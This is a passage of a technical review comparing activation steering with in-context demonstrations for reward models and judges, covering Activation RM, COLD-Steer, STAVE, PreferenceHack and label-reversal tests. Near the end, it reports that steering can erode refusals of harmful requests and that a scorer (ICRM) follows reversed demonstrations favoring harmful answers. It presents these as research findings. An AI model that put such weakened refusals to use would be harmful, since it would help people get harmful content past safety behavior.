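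Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how such states respond to new evidence. They showed models a record of coin tosses and used a vector to change the predicted chance of heads, as if the record had contained 75% heads instead of 25%. They added the vector only at the last few positions of the record and then showed 16 new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the change survived, compared with 42% when real tosses had produced the same difference. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, which shows that the new evidence removed it. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but the larger Qwen3.8-27B retained the change at least as well as it retained the effect of a real record.

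In the Bayesian account, steering stays on while the model reads the evidence. When Li and colleagues steered this way, Llama's log odds shifted by a constant amount, as the equation predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new tosses, so the effects of steering and evidence didn't simply add.

They also found that models weigh equivalent evidence differently depending on its form. A Bayesian would give a list of 64 coin tosses, or a summary of its counts, as much weight as 64 new tosses. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list had the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary 9 to 151. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67. Coin tosses are far simpler than preferences, but the result suggests that a model could give the same verdicts from a rubric as from the demonstrations behind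 it, and still respond differently when the editor adds a fifth pair.

Steering may also reach an answer by a different computation than prompting does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies function vectors in two settings, one of them English-to-Spanish translation. The researchers gave models prompts with shuffled examples and replaced the activation at one layer with the one that correct examples produce. This achieved less than 2% of the improvement from replacing activations at that layer and all later ones. The function vectors achieved 54% and 82% of that improvement in the two settings, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that correct examples normally cause. Function vectors scaled down to the normal size had almost no effect.

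Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the mismatch is. The results weaken the equation's derivation, which assumes that a steering vector moves the model along its own representation of the concept, but they don't undermine the equation's predictions about behavior.

### From personas to preferences

Bigelow and colleagues didn't test a reward model, and how their account applies to one depends on the concept being steered. If the concept is "this summary is good", steering raises the log odds of "Yes" equally for every summary, so the ranking doesn't change. Steering can change the ranking if the concept is a rule for judging summaries.

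Consider again the 60-word summary in bullet points and the 120-word summary in prose. Suppose the brevity rule gives the first a 90% chance of winning and the prose rule gives it 20%. If the model assigns 28% to the brevity rule and the rest to the prose rule, the short summary's chance is

$$0.28\times 0.9 + 0.72\times 0.2 = 0.40$$

The editor's four pairs fit both rules equally well, so they leave the probability of the brevity rule at 28%. A steering shift of +2 toward brevity raises that probability to 74% and the short summary's chance of winning to 72%. Steering could therefore help decide between two rules that the demonstrations can't distinguish.

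It could only do so with a vector that represents brevity and not prose, which probably rules out one computed from the same four pairs. Using a vector from those pairs while they are still in the prompt would also count the same evidence twice. The editor would need a vector from another source, such as long and short summaries that are all in prose. Even then, steering one concept may also change related ones. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model toward sadness also changed its belief in anger.

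A real criterion may also involve several concepts or a balance between them. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation. The relabeling task had three labels, but the steering was still between two alternatives, the old labeling and the new one.

A constant shift may be too simple to capture a change of criterion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared a model's activations for the same texts or images under different instructions, such as naming a story's topic and naming its emotion. Adding one fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change. But a fixed vector moves every input by the same amount, so it can't bring two sad stories closer together or move them away from a happy one. To nearly reproduce the new instruction's grouping, they needed a map that also mixed the dimensions of the activations.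 The fixed vector still changed the model's answers substantially, since later layers can respond to it differently for different inputs. They tested only instructions, so the fixed vector's share of the change could be different for demonstrations.

The evidence term is a separate problem. Under the equation's assumptions, reversing every label reverses the sign of the evidence, so nine reversed demonstrations would move the log odds from −2.9 to −5.9. The persona experiments never included conflicting labels, and Wang and colleagues found that such a reversal often has little effect on scorers. Hong and colleagues' results are also hard to fit to the equation, because demonstrations lowered the accuracy of two existing reward models. For such models, $\gamma$ may be close to zero, and steering would have no evidence to add to.

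Personality traits may also be an unusually good case for steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, and prompting the same kind of model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. A preference for brevity resembles a tendency, while a newspaper's rules on naming sources are closer to knowledge.

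### Computing an edit from a simulated training step

Several recent methods connect prompting and steering more directly. The experiments tested these methods on a model's own behavior, not on reward modeling, but the mechanisms could apply there too.

COLD-Steer, which Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, introduced, asks how a model's activations would change if someone trained it for one step on the examples. It then adds that change to the activations without keeping the new weights. Let $G$ be the sum of the loss gradients over $N$ examples, which points in the direction that makes the loss worse. For each new input $x$, the main version runs the model once with its normal weights $\theta$ and once with the weights moved a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along $G$. The change to the activations $Z$ is

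$$\Delta Z(x) = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon N}\big[Z(x;\theta+\varepsilon G)-Z(x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The minus sign turns a step that would increase the loss into one that decreases it. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the edit depends on the input.

For preference pairs, Sharma and Trivedi use direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that rewards a model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With standard DPO, reversing a label exactly reverses the first gradient step, so the labels determine the direction of the edit, as they do in P-TTT. However, the user has to store $G$, which is as large as the model. For 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes, compared with kilobytes for an ordinary activation edit.

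With 50 pairs per behavior, this version of COLD-Steer had the best or joint best accuracy on six of seven behaviors in Llama-2-7B-chat. On the hallucination test, where the aim was to select the hallucinated answer, it reached 96%, compared with 86% for a difference of averages and 70% for the unedited model. Ten examples in the prompt gave 46%, but that comparison favors COLD-Steer, which had five times as many.

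A version that needs less compute adds the same averaged gradient to the activations for every input. It often did no better than the unedited model on these behaviors, but it was clearly the best method for matching the opinions of demographic groups from ten examples. The main version mostly failed at that task, and Sharma and Trivedi couldn't identify why.

### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from a prompt that works and train an edit to reproduce its effect. They run a model on the same response with and without an instruction, such as one to be humorous, and subtract the activations. The instruction changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering changes every token equally. Their edit therefore has a strength that depends on the token:

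$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot A + \beta)\,z$$

Here $A$ is the token's activation, $z$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. Training sets $w$, $\beta$ and $z$, in one version by making the edited activations match those under the prompt. It uses only responses in which the prompt succeeded, so the edit can be more reliable than the prompt.

Such edits, when trained at every layer, produced three personality traits more strongly than prompting did in all three models tested, at equal coherence. Prompting was still better for format instructions in Gemma-2-9B, by 85.7% to 71.9%. Combining the two usually worked best. In Phi-3-mini, accuracy was 11.9% with neither, 62.8% with a single-layer edit, 72.5% with the prompt and 89.8% with both.

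By a rough calculation from these figures, Phi-3-mini would have reached about 97% if the two effects had added in log odds. It fell short, which suggests that users shouldn't expect the full sum of the two effects. The shortfall doesn't clearly contradict the Bayesian account, because the figures average over many kinds of instruction, some with details, such as a number of sections, that the edit doesn't represent.

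### One edited token in place of a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask in *One Token Can Be Enough* when an edit can exactly replace added text. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of the input has weight 2 and value 1, and an added prompt token would have weight 1 and value 4. Changing the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 2 has the same effect as adding the prompt token, since $2\times1+1\times4=3\times2$.

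Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding a single vector to the token's activation can make both changes for one attention head if the rest of the context is held fixed. The weights also depend on which token is reading the context, so an edit that is exact for one reading token may be only approximate for another. The possible error grows with the reading token's distance from those for which the match is exact. Longer prompts usually make the match harder to maintain, which is a problem for the editor's long examples.

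The proof motivated prefix steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token and sometimes at the next few tokens. In four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. It even influenced the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might benefit in the same way. Stopping early would not help a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, because it has no later tokens to steer.

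## Which method judges better from the same examples

Activation RM scored higher overall than demonstrations in every comparison its developers published, but the two methods never had the same number of examples. The first version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, from July 2025, tested two open models that read text and images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers set aside the first 130 pairs in each section of RewardBench as labeled examples and tested on the other 2,465 pairs. Activation RM could use all 130 to edit the model for that section, while the judge with demonstrations had eight in its prompt. The table gives percent accuracy.

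| Method | Labeled examples | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0 | 57.93 | 71.97 |
| Prompted judge, majority of three verdicts | 0 | 57.65 | 71.52 |
| Judge with demonstrations | 8 | 50.71 | 74.56 |
| Sparse attention vectors | not stated | 64.50 | 74.50 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | not reported | 73.56 |
| Activation RM | up to 130 | 68.84 | 77.24 |

GPT-4o scored 87.63% without any examples, so on this test a stronger judge mattered more than the choice between an edit and demonstrations.

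On Qwen, the edit scored 2.7 points higher than demonstrations, a difference of 66 pairs. The sampling error on each score is just under 0.9 points, so the lead is probably real for this kind of test. The gap is much wider on LLaVA, partly because the demonstrations made that model worse. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 82.89% to 43.42%, which is worse than guessing. If the demonstrations had had no effect, accuracy would have stayed near 83%, so something in the longer prompt must have made its judgments worse or kept it from giving a readable verdict. Granite Vision, a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, scored 50.02% with demonstrations and 58.17% with the edit.

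### Where the edit gained and lost

Qwen judged 76 more reasoning pairs and 16 more chat pairs correctly with the edit than with eight demonstrations, but 14 fewer hard chat pairs and 12 fewer safety pairs.

On RewardBench, the edit raised each model's safety score by only about 2 points over its score without examples, but it raised Qwen's reasoning score by 8 points and LLaVA's by 16. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that a few examples define safety better than math. One possible reason is that right and wrong answers in the reasoning section differ in some surface feature that the examples reveal. The researchers also took the first 130 pairs in each section instead of a random sample. If the safety section groups its questions by source, the examples could have missed whole types of question.

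Multimodal RewardBench, which asks models to compare answers about images, supports the explanation better. LLaVA's overall accuracy was 51.57% with demonstrations and 53.75% with the edit, and Qwen's was 65.98% and 69.27%. Most of the difference comes from the safety category, where LLaVA scored 38.10% with demonstrations and 81.62% with the edit, and Qwen scored 76.19% and 98.15%. In the other six categories, LLaVA averaged 54.5% with demonstrations and 51.0% with the edit, which is close to guessing, and Qwen averaged 62.7% and 63.7%.

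Without examples, LLaVA scored only 4.90% on safety, either because it almost always preferred the wrong answer or because it often failed to give a usable verdict. Its score rose to 49.21% when the researchers read the verdict from token probabilities instead of the written reply, which suggests the second explanation. Some of the edit's gain on safety may therefore come from getting the model to give a usable verdict.

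### Unequal examples and unequal prompts

The researchers also made edits for Qwen from smaller sets of examples. With an edit made from 12 examples, Qwen scored 76.06%, still 1.5 points higher than with eight demonstrations. The difference is 37 pairs, few enough that a different choice of examples could close the gap. The researchers don't report whether the 12 included the labeled examples used to choose attention heads. They also didn't try more than eight demonstrations, so it's unclear whether Qwen would have improved with 12 or more in its prompt.

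More examples barely helped the edit. It scored 76.67% with 20 examples, 75.98% with 40, 76.88% with 80 and 77.24% with 130. Using 40 examples did slightly worse than using 12, and the total gain was 29 pairs, though the paper describes performance as scaling with the number of examples. If the edit were learning a detailed standard from the labels, ten times as many labels should probably have helped more. The examples may mainly have shown the model what kind of task it was doing, since RewardBench tests a general idea of quality that Qwen already has.

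LLaVA and Qwen both scored highest when each prompt used to record activations contained two solved examples, although more examples generally improve the results according to the paper's text. LLaVA scored 68.84% with two, 64.91% with four and 64.95% with eight. Qwen scored 75.82% with two, 75.50% with four and 75.46% with twelve. The paper's scores for Qwen with eight are identical to LLaVA's with four in every section, so they are probably a copying error.

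Those Qwen edits used a pool of 80 examples, the same number that gave 76.88% in the sample-size test. The edit's score can thus shift by about a point when the researchers change a setting, and its lead over demonstrations with 12 examples is only slightly larger.

The prompts were also unequal. In the paper's printed code, the judge with demonstrations is told to explain its comparison before giving a verdict, but the demonstrations contain only verdicts. The model must either imitate them and skip the explanation or write one without an example. The template for one benchmark also shows verdicts in double square brackets but asks for single ones, which could lower accuracy if the program that reads the replies accepts only one format. The templates for scoring by token probability ask for a single letter, so they avoid both problems.

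Without examples or an edit, scoring by token probabilities gave Qwen 50.06% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, although the same model reached 71.97% when it wrote out its verdict. The main text describes a scorer that uses the probability of "Yes" for one answer at a time, but the printed template for this baseline contains two answers and a request for "A" or "B". If the code used the probability of "Yes" after that prompt, the scores could easily be near chance. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so it's difficult to tell how much the edit adds to a properly working scorer of the same kind.

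It's also unclear whether an edited judge benefits from reasoning before it answers. The paper reports in one place that reasoning has little effect on Activation RM, but its conclusion says reasoning improves results. The only published scores with reasoning are for the unedited judge, whose accuracy fell from 71.97% to 70.18% when it reasoned first.

LoRA was trained on the same 130 examples as the largest edit, so in terms of data it is the fairest comparison. It scored lower than the edit made from 12 examples. However, the paper reports only one LoRA configuration, and the results of light fine-tuning on so little data can depend heavily on the settings. At least one LoRA figure must also be wrong, because the four section scores average 75.4% but the paper gives their average as 73.5%.

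### Learning a preference the prompt leaves out

The largest gaps between the methods are on PreferenceHack, the team's own benchmark. It has six sets of pairs, each with 80 pairs to use as examples and 920 for testing. In every pair, only the wrong answer has a feature that might mislead a judge, such as extra length, a list format or a flattering tone.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading answers. In the length set, the right answers are short, human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to summarize the same posts in about five repetitive sentences without adding any facts. For the format set, GPT-4o-mini turned rejected chatbot replies into unhelpful lists. For the positivity set, it rewrote good answers to flatter the reader and leave out anything useful. The other three sets apply the same changes to incorrect image captions.

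The table gives percent accuracy on the text sets. Activation RM used 80 examples per set, and the judge with demonstrations again had eight.

| Method | Qwen: length | Qwen: format | Qwen: positivity | LLaVA: length | LLaVA: format | LLaVA: positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | 1.41 | 41.63 | 88.70 | 14.46 | 44.89 | 59.24 |
| Judge with demonstrations | 8.70 | 47.39 | 87.28 | 23.15 | 37.50 | 57.17 |
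| Token probabilities, no examples | 17.72 | 50.65 | 93.59 | 45.54 | 47.17 | 76.96 |
| Sparse attention vectors | 73.50 | 65.75 | 93.80 | 45.80 | 75.30 | 86.45 |
| Activation RM | 78.37 | 68.26 | 96.74 | 49.24 | 79.89 | 90.11 |

GPT-4o, which was given no examples, scored 3.91% on length, 48.04% on format and 92.39% on positivity. On the length set, only examples could have shown what the researchers wanted. The paper nonetheless presents Activation RM's lead over GPT-4o as evidence of resistance to reward hacking.

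A score of 3.91% means that GPT-4o almost always chose the longer summary, which isn't clearly a mistake. According to the main text, the wrong answers keep their factual errors, but the instructions for writing the long summaries don't introduce any errors. The judge's prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward, then says not to be swayed by superficial factors like length. A careful reader could follow that prompt and still prefer an accurate five-sentence summary to a much shorter one.

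The length set therefore tests whether a method can pick up an unstated preference for brevity, which is very close to the editor's problem. Demonstrations mostly failed at this, but the edit raised Qwen's score from 1.41% to 78.37%, even though the prompt partly favored the opposite. Eighty demonstrations might have done better than eight, but the 70-point gap between the methods is so large that the difference in the number of examples may not explain all of it.

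The instruction "prefer the shorter summary" might have been enough, but it wasn't tested. A program that always chose the shorter summary would probably get nearly every pair right, so 78.37% is a modest score. On LLaVA, the edit was no better than guessing. Most of LLaVA's improvement came from the switch to token probabilities, which raised its score from 14.46% to 45.54% without any examples.

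Sparse attention vectors, which don't insert anything, came within 5 points of the edit on all six text scores. So much of the edit's advantage over demonstrations may come from using labels to find informative heads, regardless of how the method then uses those heads.

PreferenceHack can't detect overcorrection, because the longer summary is always the wrong one and a judge that rejected every long answer would get a perfect score. RM-Bench avoids this problem because its right answers also vary in style. The image sets share PreferenceHack's limitation, even though their wrong captions contain real errors. Qwen's accuracy on the long-caption set rose from 25.40% with demonstrations to 84.25% with the edit, but the model could have learned either to check captions against the image or to reject long ones.

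The examples also don't show whether the edit learned to favor short summaries or casual human writing, because people wrote all the short summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the long ones. Either preference would score well on this set.

The July 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* repeats the claim that its method surpasses GPT-4o on PreferenceHack. It also claims that the method tolerates noisy examples. That second claim needs evidence that correct labels matter, because a method that barely used the labels would also tolerate wrong ones.

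### Vectors and demonstrations on other tasks

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors with demonstrations on simpler tasks and in many more models. It tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks that included naming antonyms, capitals and past tenses and translating single words. For each model and task, the researchers added a vector to a prompt without examples and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five demonstrations.

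The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the five-demonstration accuracy.

| Vector | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures favor the vectors because each one is from the best layer for that model and task, and because the function vectors came from prompts with ten examples, twice as many as in the prompts they were compared with.

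The best settings also varied widely. Todd and colleagues had needed only 10 attention heads in GPT-J, but in one version of Mistral 7B, a function vector for naming capitals had no effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, about half the model's heads. Instruction-tuned models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, and worse to task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural reason for the variation and found no clear pattern.

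Activation RM searches for the attention heads to edit, which should avoid some of the failures of default settings. But its developers tested it on only three models, so a user with a different model would have to check that the edit works on it.

Vectors can match demonstrations when researchers train them on enough labeled data. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, introduced STAVE, which adds two trained vectors to the embeddings that enter the first layer. A "readout" vector goes to the tokens just before the answer, and a "context" vector goes to the rest of the prompt. If $N$ tokens share a vector $w$, each token's embedding $e$ becomes

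$$\tilde e = e + \frac{w}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the total size of the change the same for any prompt length. This is also why one vector for the whole prompt works poorly. If one token before the answer affects the loss and 99 others hardly do, a shared vector gives that token only a tenth ($1/\sqrt{100}$) of the change it would get from its own vector of the same total size. In one model, the final token and the words that introduce the answer accounted for 76% of the loss gradient, but a single vector would have given them less than 2% of the update.

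STAVE trains both vectors to make correct answers more likely, using each question once with demonstrations in the prompt and once without them. On 18 simple text tasks, the averages over five older models with up to 12 billion parameters were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 12.5 |
| Function vector | 48.2 |
| Task vector | 75.8 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 77.7 |
| 5 demonstrations | 86.8 |
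| 15 demonstrations | 90.8 |
| SITE, which edits attention heads | 91.0 |
| STAVE | 91.5 |

The differences among the last three are small, but STAVE trains on up to 256 labeled questions per task. Its results therefore show that two vectors can hold as much useful information about these tasks as 15 demonstrations, but not that STAVE can learn those vectors from only 15 examples. On image tasks, STAVE lost a few points when trained on a tenth of its usual data.

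Ding and colleagues also examined what the vectors contribute. Without them, one vision-language model often gave the first word of the correct answer a higher probability than the first words of the task's other possible answers, but almost never produced it. The readout vector alone got the model to answer in the expected form. The context vector alone improved the ranking of the possible answers but rarely changed the output, and using both vectors worked best.

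This is a plausible explanation for the RewardBench results. If an edit works largely by getting a model to express a judgment it can already make, 12 examples could do nearly as well as 130, and the gains would be largest in a model like LLaVA that has trouble with the judge's prompt. Nobody has tested whether Activation RM works this way.

The same experiments suggest that vision-language models may be a poor choice for measuring how much demonstrations help. On questions about images, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 68.6% with eight demonstrations, 66.2% with 16 and 62.6% with 32. Idefics2-8B dropped from 67.6% with 16 to 53.8% with 32. Image captioning kept improving for longer as demonstrations were added, so the problem varies by task. The Activation RM tests used vision-language models even for text-only tasks, and a text model of the same size might have made better use of the demonstrations.

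### When the same comparison has two right answers

Most of the tasks so far have one correct answer per question, but in the editor's task the right choice depends on the criterion. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to the editor's, asking which of two objects is more like a third, either in size or in kind. An orange is closer to a baseball in size, but closer to a watermelon in kind.

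The objects were 46 round things, some of them fruits and vegetables and the rest manufactured, and both groups had similar ranges of size. The researchers tested Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, on 2,500 comparisons per method. When testing prompts, they stated the criterion or illustrated it with solved examples. They asked the edited models only which object was more similar, so the criterion had to come from the edit. They tried three kinds of edit: task vectors, differences between average activations and, in the smaller Gemma model, features from a sparse autoencoder.

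Prompting was more accurate than the edits for both criteria in all three models. With a neutral prompt, the models tended to compare objects by kind, and the edits did not easily get them to compare by size instead. The same difficulty could arise when editing a model that already favors thorough summaries.

The researchers also used the choices to make two-dimensional maps, placing objects close together if a person or model often judged them similar. For similarity in kind, the maps from prompted models correlated with the human map at about 0.76 to 0.82, and most of the edits did worse. For similarity in size, prompting had no clear advantage. The correlation was 0.63 for the larger Gemma model when given an instruction and 0.44 when given solved examples, while the autoencoder features reached 0.56 in the smaller Gemma model. Prompts could therefore get more of the individual comparisons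 right without reproducing the overall pattern of human judgments.

These edits were simpler than Activation RM, and the criteria were easy to state, but the results still suggest caution about PreferenceHack. On a task where the criterion determines the answer, prompts did better once they included a clear criterion or consistently formatted examples.

### Effects on other abilities

An edit that improves judgments by one criterion may damage something else the judge needs. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods for making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a given concept in their replies. They scored success from 0 to 2 and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, math, instruction following, bias and safety.

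In both models, any activation edit that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused greater side effects on average. In one test with the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of the replies by 0.11, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The strongest edit, a version of the method by Heyman and Vandeputte that acts at every layer, raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. Adding a simple difference between averages raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

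Stronger edits usually had larger side effects, although some weak edits slightly improved other abilities. Side effects also tended to be larger when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. In those languages, the simple difference between averages kept nearly all of its effect on the concept, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. The loss from prompting also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20.

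The ranking of side effects depends on how the researchers weighted them, and those weights may not suit a judge as well as a chatbot. A judge that outputs one letter doesn't need fluency, but it must know the subject and follow an argument, because a brief summary with a false claim should still lose to an accurate one. Activation RM's high reasoning scores on RewardBench suggest that its edits didn't broadly damage reasoning. However, the researchers made a separate edit for each section of the benchmark and don't report testing any edit on a different section, so an edit for brevity could still make a judge worse at noticing factual errors.

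Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Simple averages kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples, while the strongest edit needed many more. Someone with four pairs may therefore have only a weak edit available. Increasing its strength could help but would also cause more side effects. Activation RM as described has no strength setting, because it replaces each selected head's output with the average.

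Steering can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the intended change is unrelated to safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters toward or away from traits such as self-awareness, and the models complied with harmful requests more often. In the largest model, the average compliance rate roughly tripled.

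The steering vector likely overlaps with the directions in the model's activations that control refusal. Removing the known refusal direction from the vector helped only a little. Li and Kasneci instead trained a new direction to remove, penalizing changes to the intended effect and refusals of harmless requests. This brought compliance back to about its original level or below and kept most of the intended effect.

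A judge doesn't carry out the requests it reads, so this danger doesn't apply directly. But a judge that scores safety may use some of the same activations to recognize a harmful answer. An edit for brevity could then unintentionally change its safety scores, and a test on summaries alone wouldn't reveal the change.

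## Whether the model learns the preference the examples express

A model judging summaries can pick the ones an editor wants without learning anything from the editor's labels. Suppose the editor prefers short summaries and the model already did too. After reading four pairs labeled by the editor, the model chooses correctly in 80 of 100 test cases, but it would have done as well without them. Testing the model with and without the demonstrations would reveal this. If the model does better with them, however, the test can't show whether it learned the editor's preference or only how to format a verdict.

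Reversing every label in the example pairs is a clearer test because it also reverses the right answers to the test cases. A judge that ignores the labels still picks the short summaries, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, while one that follows them stays near 80%.

The test works only if the reversed examples determine the right answer. The original four pairs didn't determine whether a 60-word summary in bullet points is preferred to a 120-word summary in prose, so the reversed pairs can't either. The labels also need to be balanced. If three of the four demonstrations end in "A", reversing the labels makes three of them end in "B", and a judge that copies the more common letter will seem to have learned the new preference.

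### From random labels to reversed ones

In 2022, Min and colleagues gave language models demonstrations with random labels and found that accuracy barely fell, which raised doubts about whether labels matter. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, points out that this tests how well a model tolerates noise, not whether it can adopt a consistent new rule. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, and the examples still show what the inputs look like and which answers are allowed.

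Consistently reversed labels have a much larger effect. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews with 90.4% accuracy when given no examples and 92.5% when given eight correct ones. Eight reversed examples lowered its accuracy to 47.4%, which means it gave the reversed label only 52.6% of the time. The examples stopped the model from reliably using "positive" and "negative" in their usual sense, but did not teach it to swap them consistently.

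The paper concludes that a few examples can't override the meaning of a label in models of this size. Its main measure doesn't support this, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, and no prediction can match both. More examples can also have a stronger effect. Bigelow and colleagues got a model to adopt swapped sentiment labels, though this took many more demonstrations than getting it to adopt a persona.

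Preference labels should be easier to reverse than sentiment labels in one respect. Labeling a glowing review "negative" contradicts the meaning of the word, but "Preferred: A" can apply to any summary. The demonstrations still have to override the model's existing preference between the summaries.

### Scorers that use the examples but not the labels

Wang and colleagues trained reward models to read four of a user's past preference pairs in the prompt, then tested whether reversing labels changed the models' predictions. They swapped the labels in some or all of the pairs and worked out which simulated users could have made the resulting choices. They kept a case only if all of those users would prefer the other answer in the new pair, so a model that followed the labels should always have changed its prediction.

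On average, the scorers changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap, compared with 77.81% for P-TTT, which writes the pairs into fast weights by a fixed rule.

Some predictions probably stayed the same under P-TTT because the right answer initially scored high enough to stay ahead with either the original or the reversed labels. Others may come from histories in which only some labels were reversed.

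The scorers with demonstrations did use the examples in some way. On UF-P-2, which has two types of simulated user, adding examples to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on its training cases from 48.44% to 97.06%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before.

Memorization could produce the same result. The examples came from a pool of 100 pairs, which allows about 3.9 million different sets of four, and there were only 7,516 training cases. Nearly every case would therefore have had its own set, so a model could learn to recognize the set and recall the answer that went with it. It could do this without using the labels, but the memorized answers would not help with new cases.

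Accuracy on new cases stayed close to chance. A scorer without any user information did no better than guessing, so the two types of user probably disagreed about most of the test pairs. A scorer would then need the labels to do well, so the low accuracy already suggested that the models weren't using them. The low flip rate confirms that these tiny models failed to learn the task, but it doesn't show that a larger model, or one that had learned the task, would also ignore the labels.

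The researchers also tried an instruction that explained the labels and told the model to infer the user's preferences from them. They added it to the prompt in both training and testing, but only for Qwen.

| Qwen with demonstrations | UF-P-2: flip rate | UF-P-2: accuracy | UF-P-4: flip rate | UF-P-4: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 6.83% | 53.33% | 20.82% | 60.46% |
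| With the instruction | 8.98% | 53.97% | 8.17% | 58.80% |

The instruction made little difference on UF-P-2 and made both measures worse on UF-P-4. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the difficulty may be intrinsic to in-context learning. A result from one instruction in one very small model is weak evidence for that, especially since another team has trained a scorer that does follow reversed labels.

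### A scorer that follows reversed preferences

That scorer is ICRM, which is trained to take its criterion from demonstrations. Hong and colleagues tested it on two collections of preferences about safe, honest and helpful answers, first with the original labels and then with every label reversed, so that the demonstrations favored harmful or dishonest answers. ICRM followed the reversed demonstrations more often as their number grew, and its accuracy on the reversed labels reached 89%. The researchers note that someone could misuse this ability, and they recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations.

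Language models already distinguish safe from unsafe content well, so ICRM may only have had to infer which one the demonstrations favored. Learning a newspaper's house style from examples could be harder. Still, a scorer that ignored the labels could not have reached 89% when judged by the reverse of the usual standard.

Hong and colleagues also tested mixed preferences. They reversed a share $r$ of the demonstrations, from none to all in steps of 10%, and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on new pairs. The demonstrations were about the safety of chatbot answers, while the new pairs were about moral dilemmas. If $\hat p(r)$ is the share of new pairs on which ICRM followed the reversed preference, the calibration error is

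$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r}\left|\hat p(r)-r\right|$$

For example, if 30% of the labels are reversed and the scorer follows the reversed preference on 38% of the new pairs, that mixture contributes an error of 0.08. A scorer that chose at random would have an average error of 0.27. ICRM's error was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64. Qwen3-4B, used as a prompted judge, had a larger error than ICRM at every number of demonstrations tested.

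A low error on this measure isn't always what a user wants. If the editor mislabels one pair in ten by accident, a scorer with zero error would repeat the mistake on a tenth of new summaries. A scorer that always followed the majority of the labels would avoid this, but its calibration error would be 0.18. The measure is better suited to a scorer meant to represent a group of people who disagree than to one meant to learn one person's rule from imperfect labels.

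### The part of the loss that matters

Hong and colleagues trained four versions of the same model on the same data, with demonstrations in the prompt, to separate the effect of ICRM's Beta distribution from that of the penalty in its loss. The table gives the calibration error on safety preferences (lower is better).

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
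| Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with a penalty that shrinks as demonstrations are added | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution alone hardly helped. Without the penalty, both kinds of scorer had errors close to the 0.27 expected from tossing a coin, and more demonstrations made little difference. With the penalty, the error fell as the number of demonstrations grew, even when the penalty's weight stayed constant. Shrinking the penalty reduced the error further with 32 demonstrations but increased it with four.

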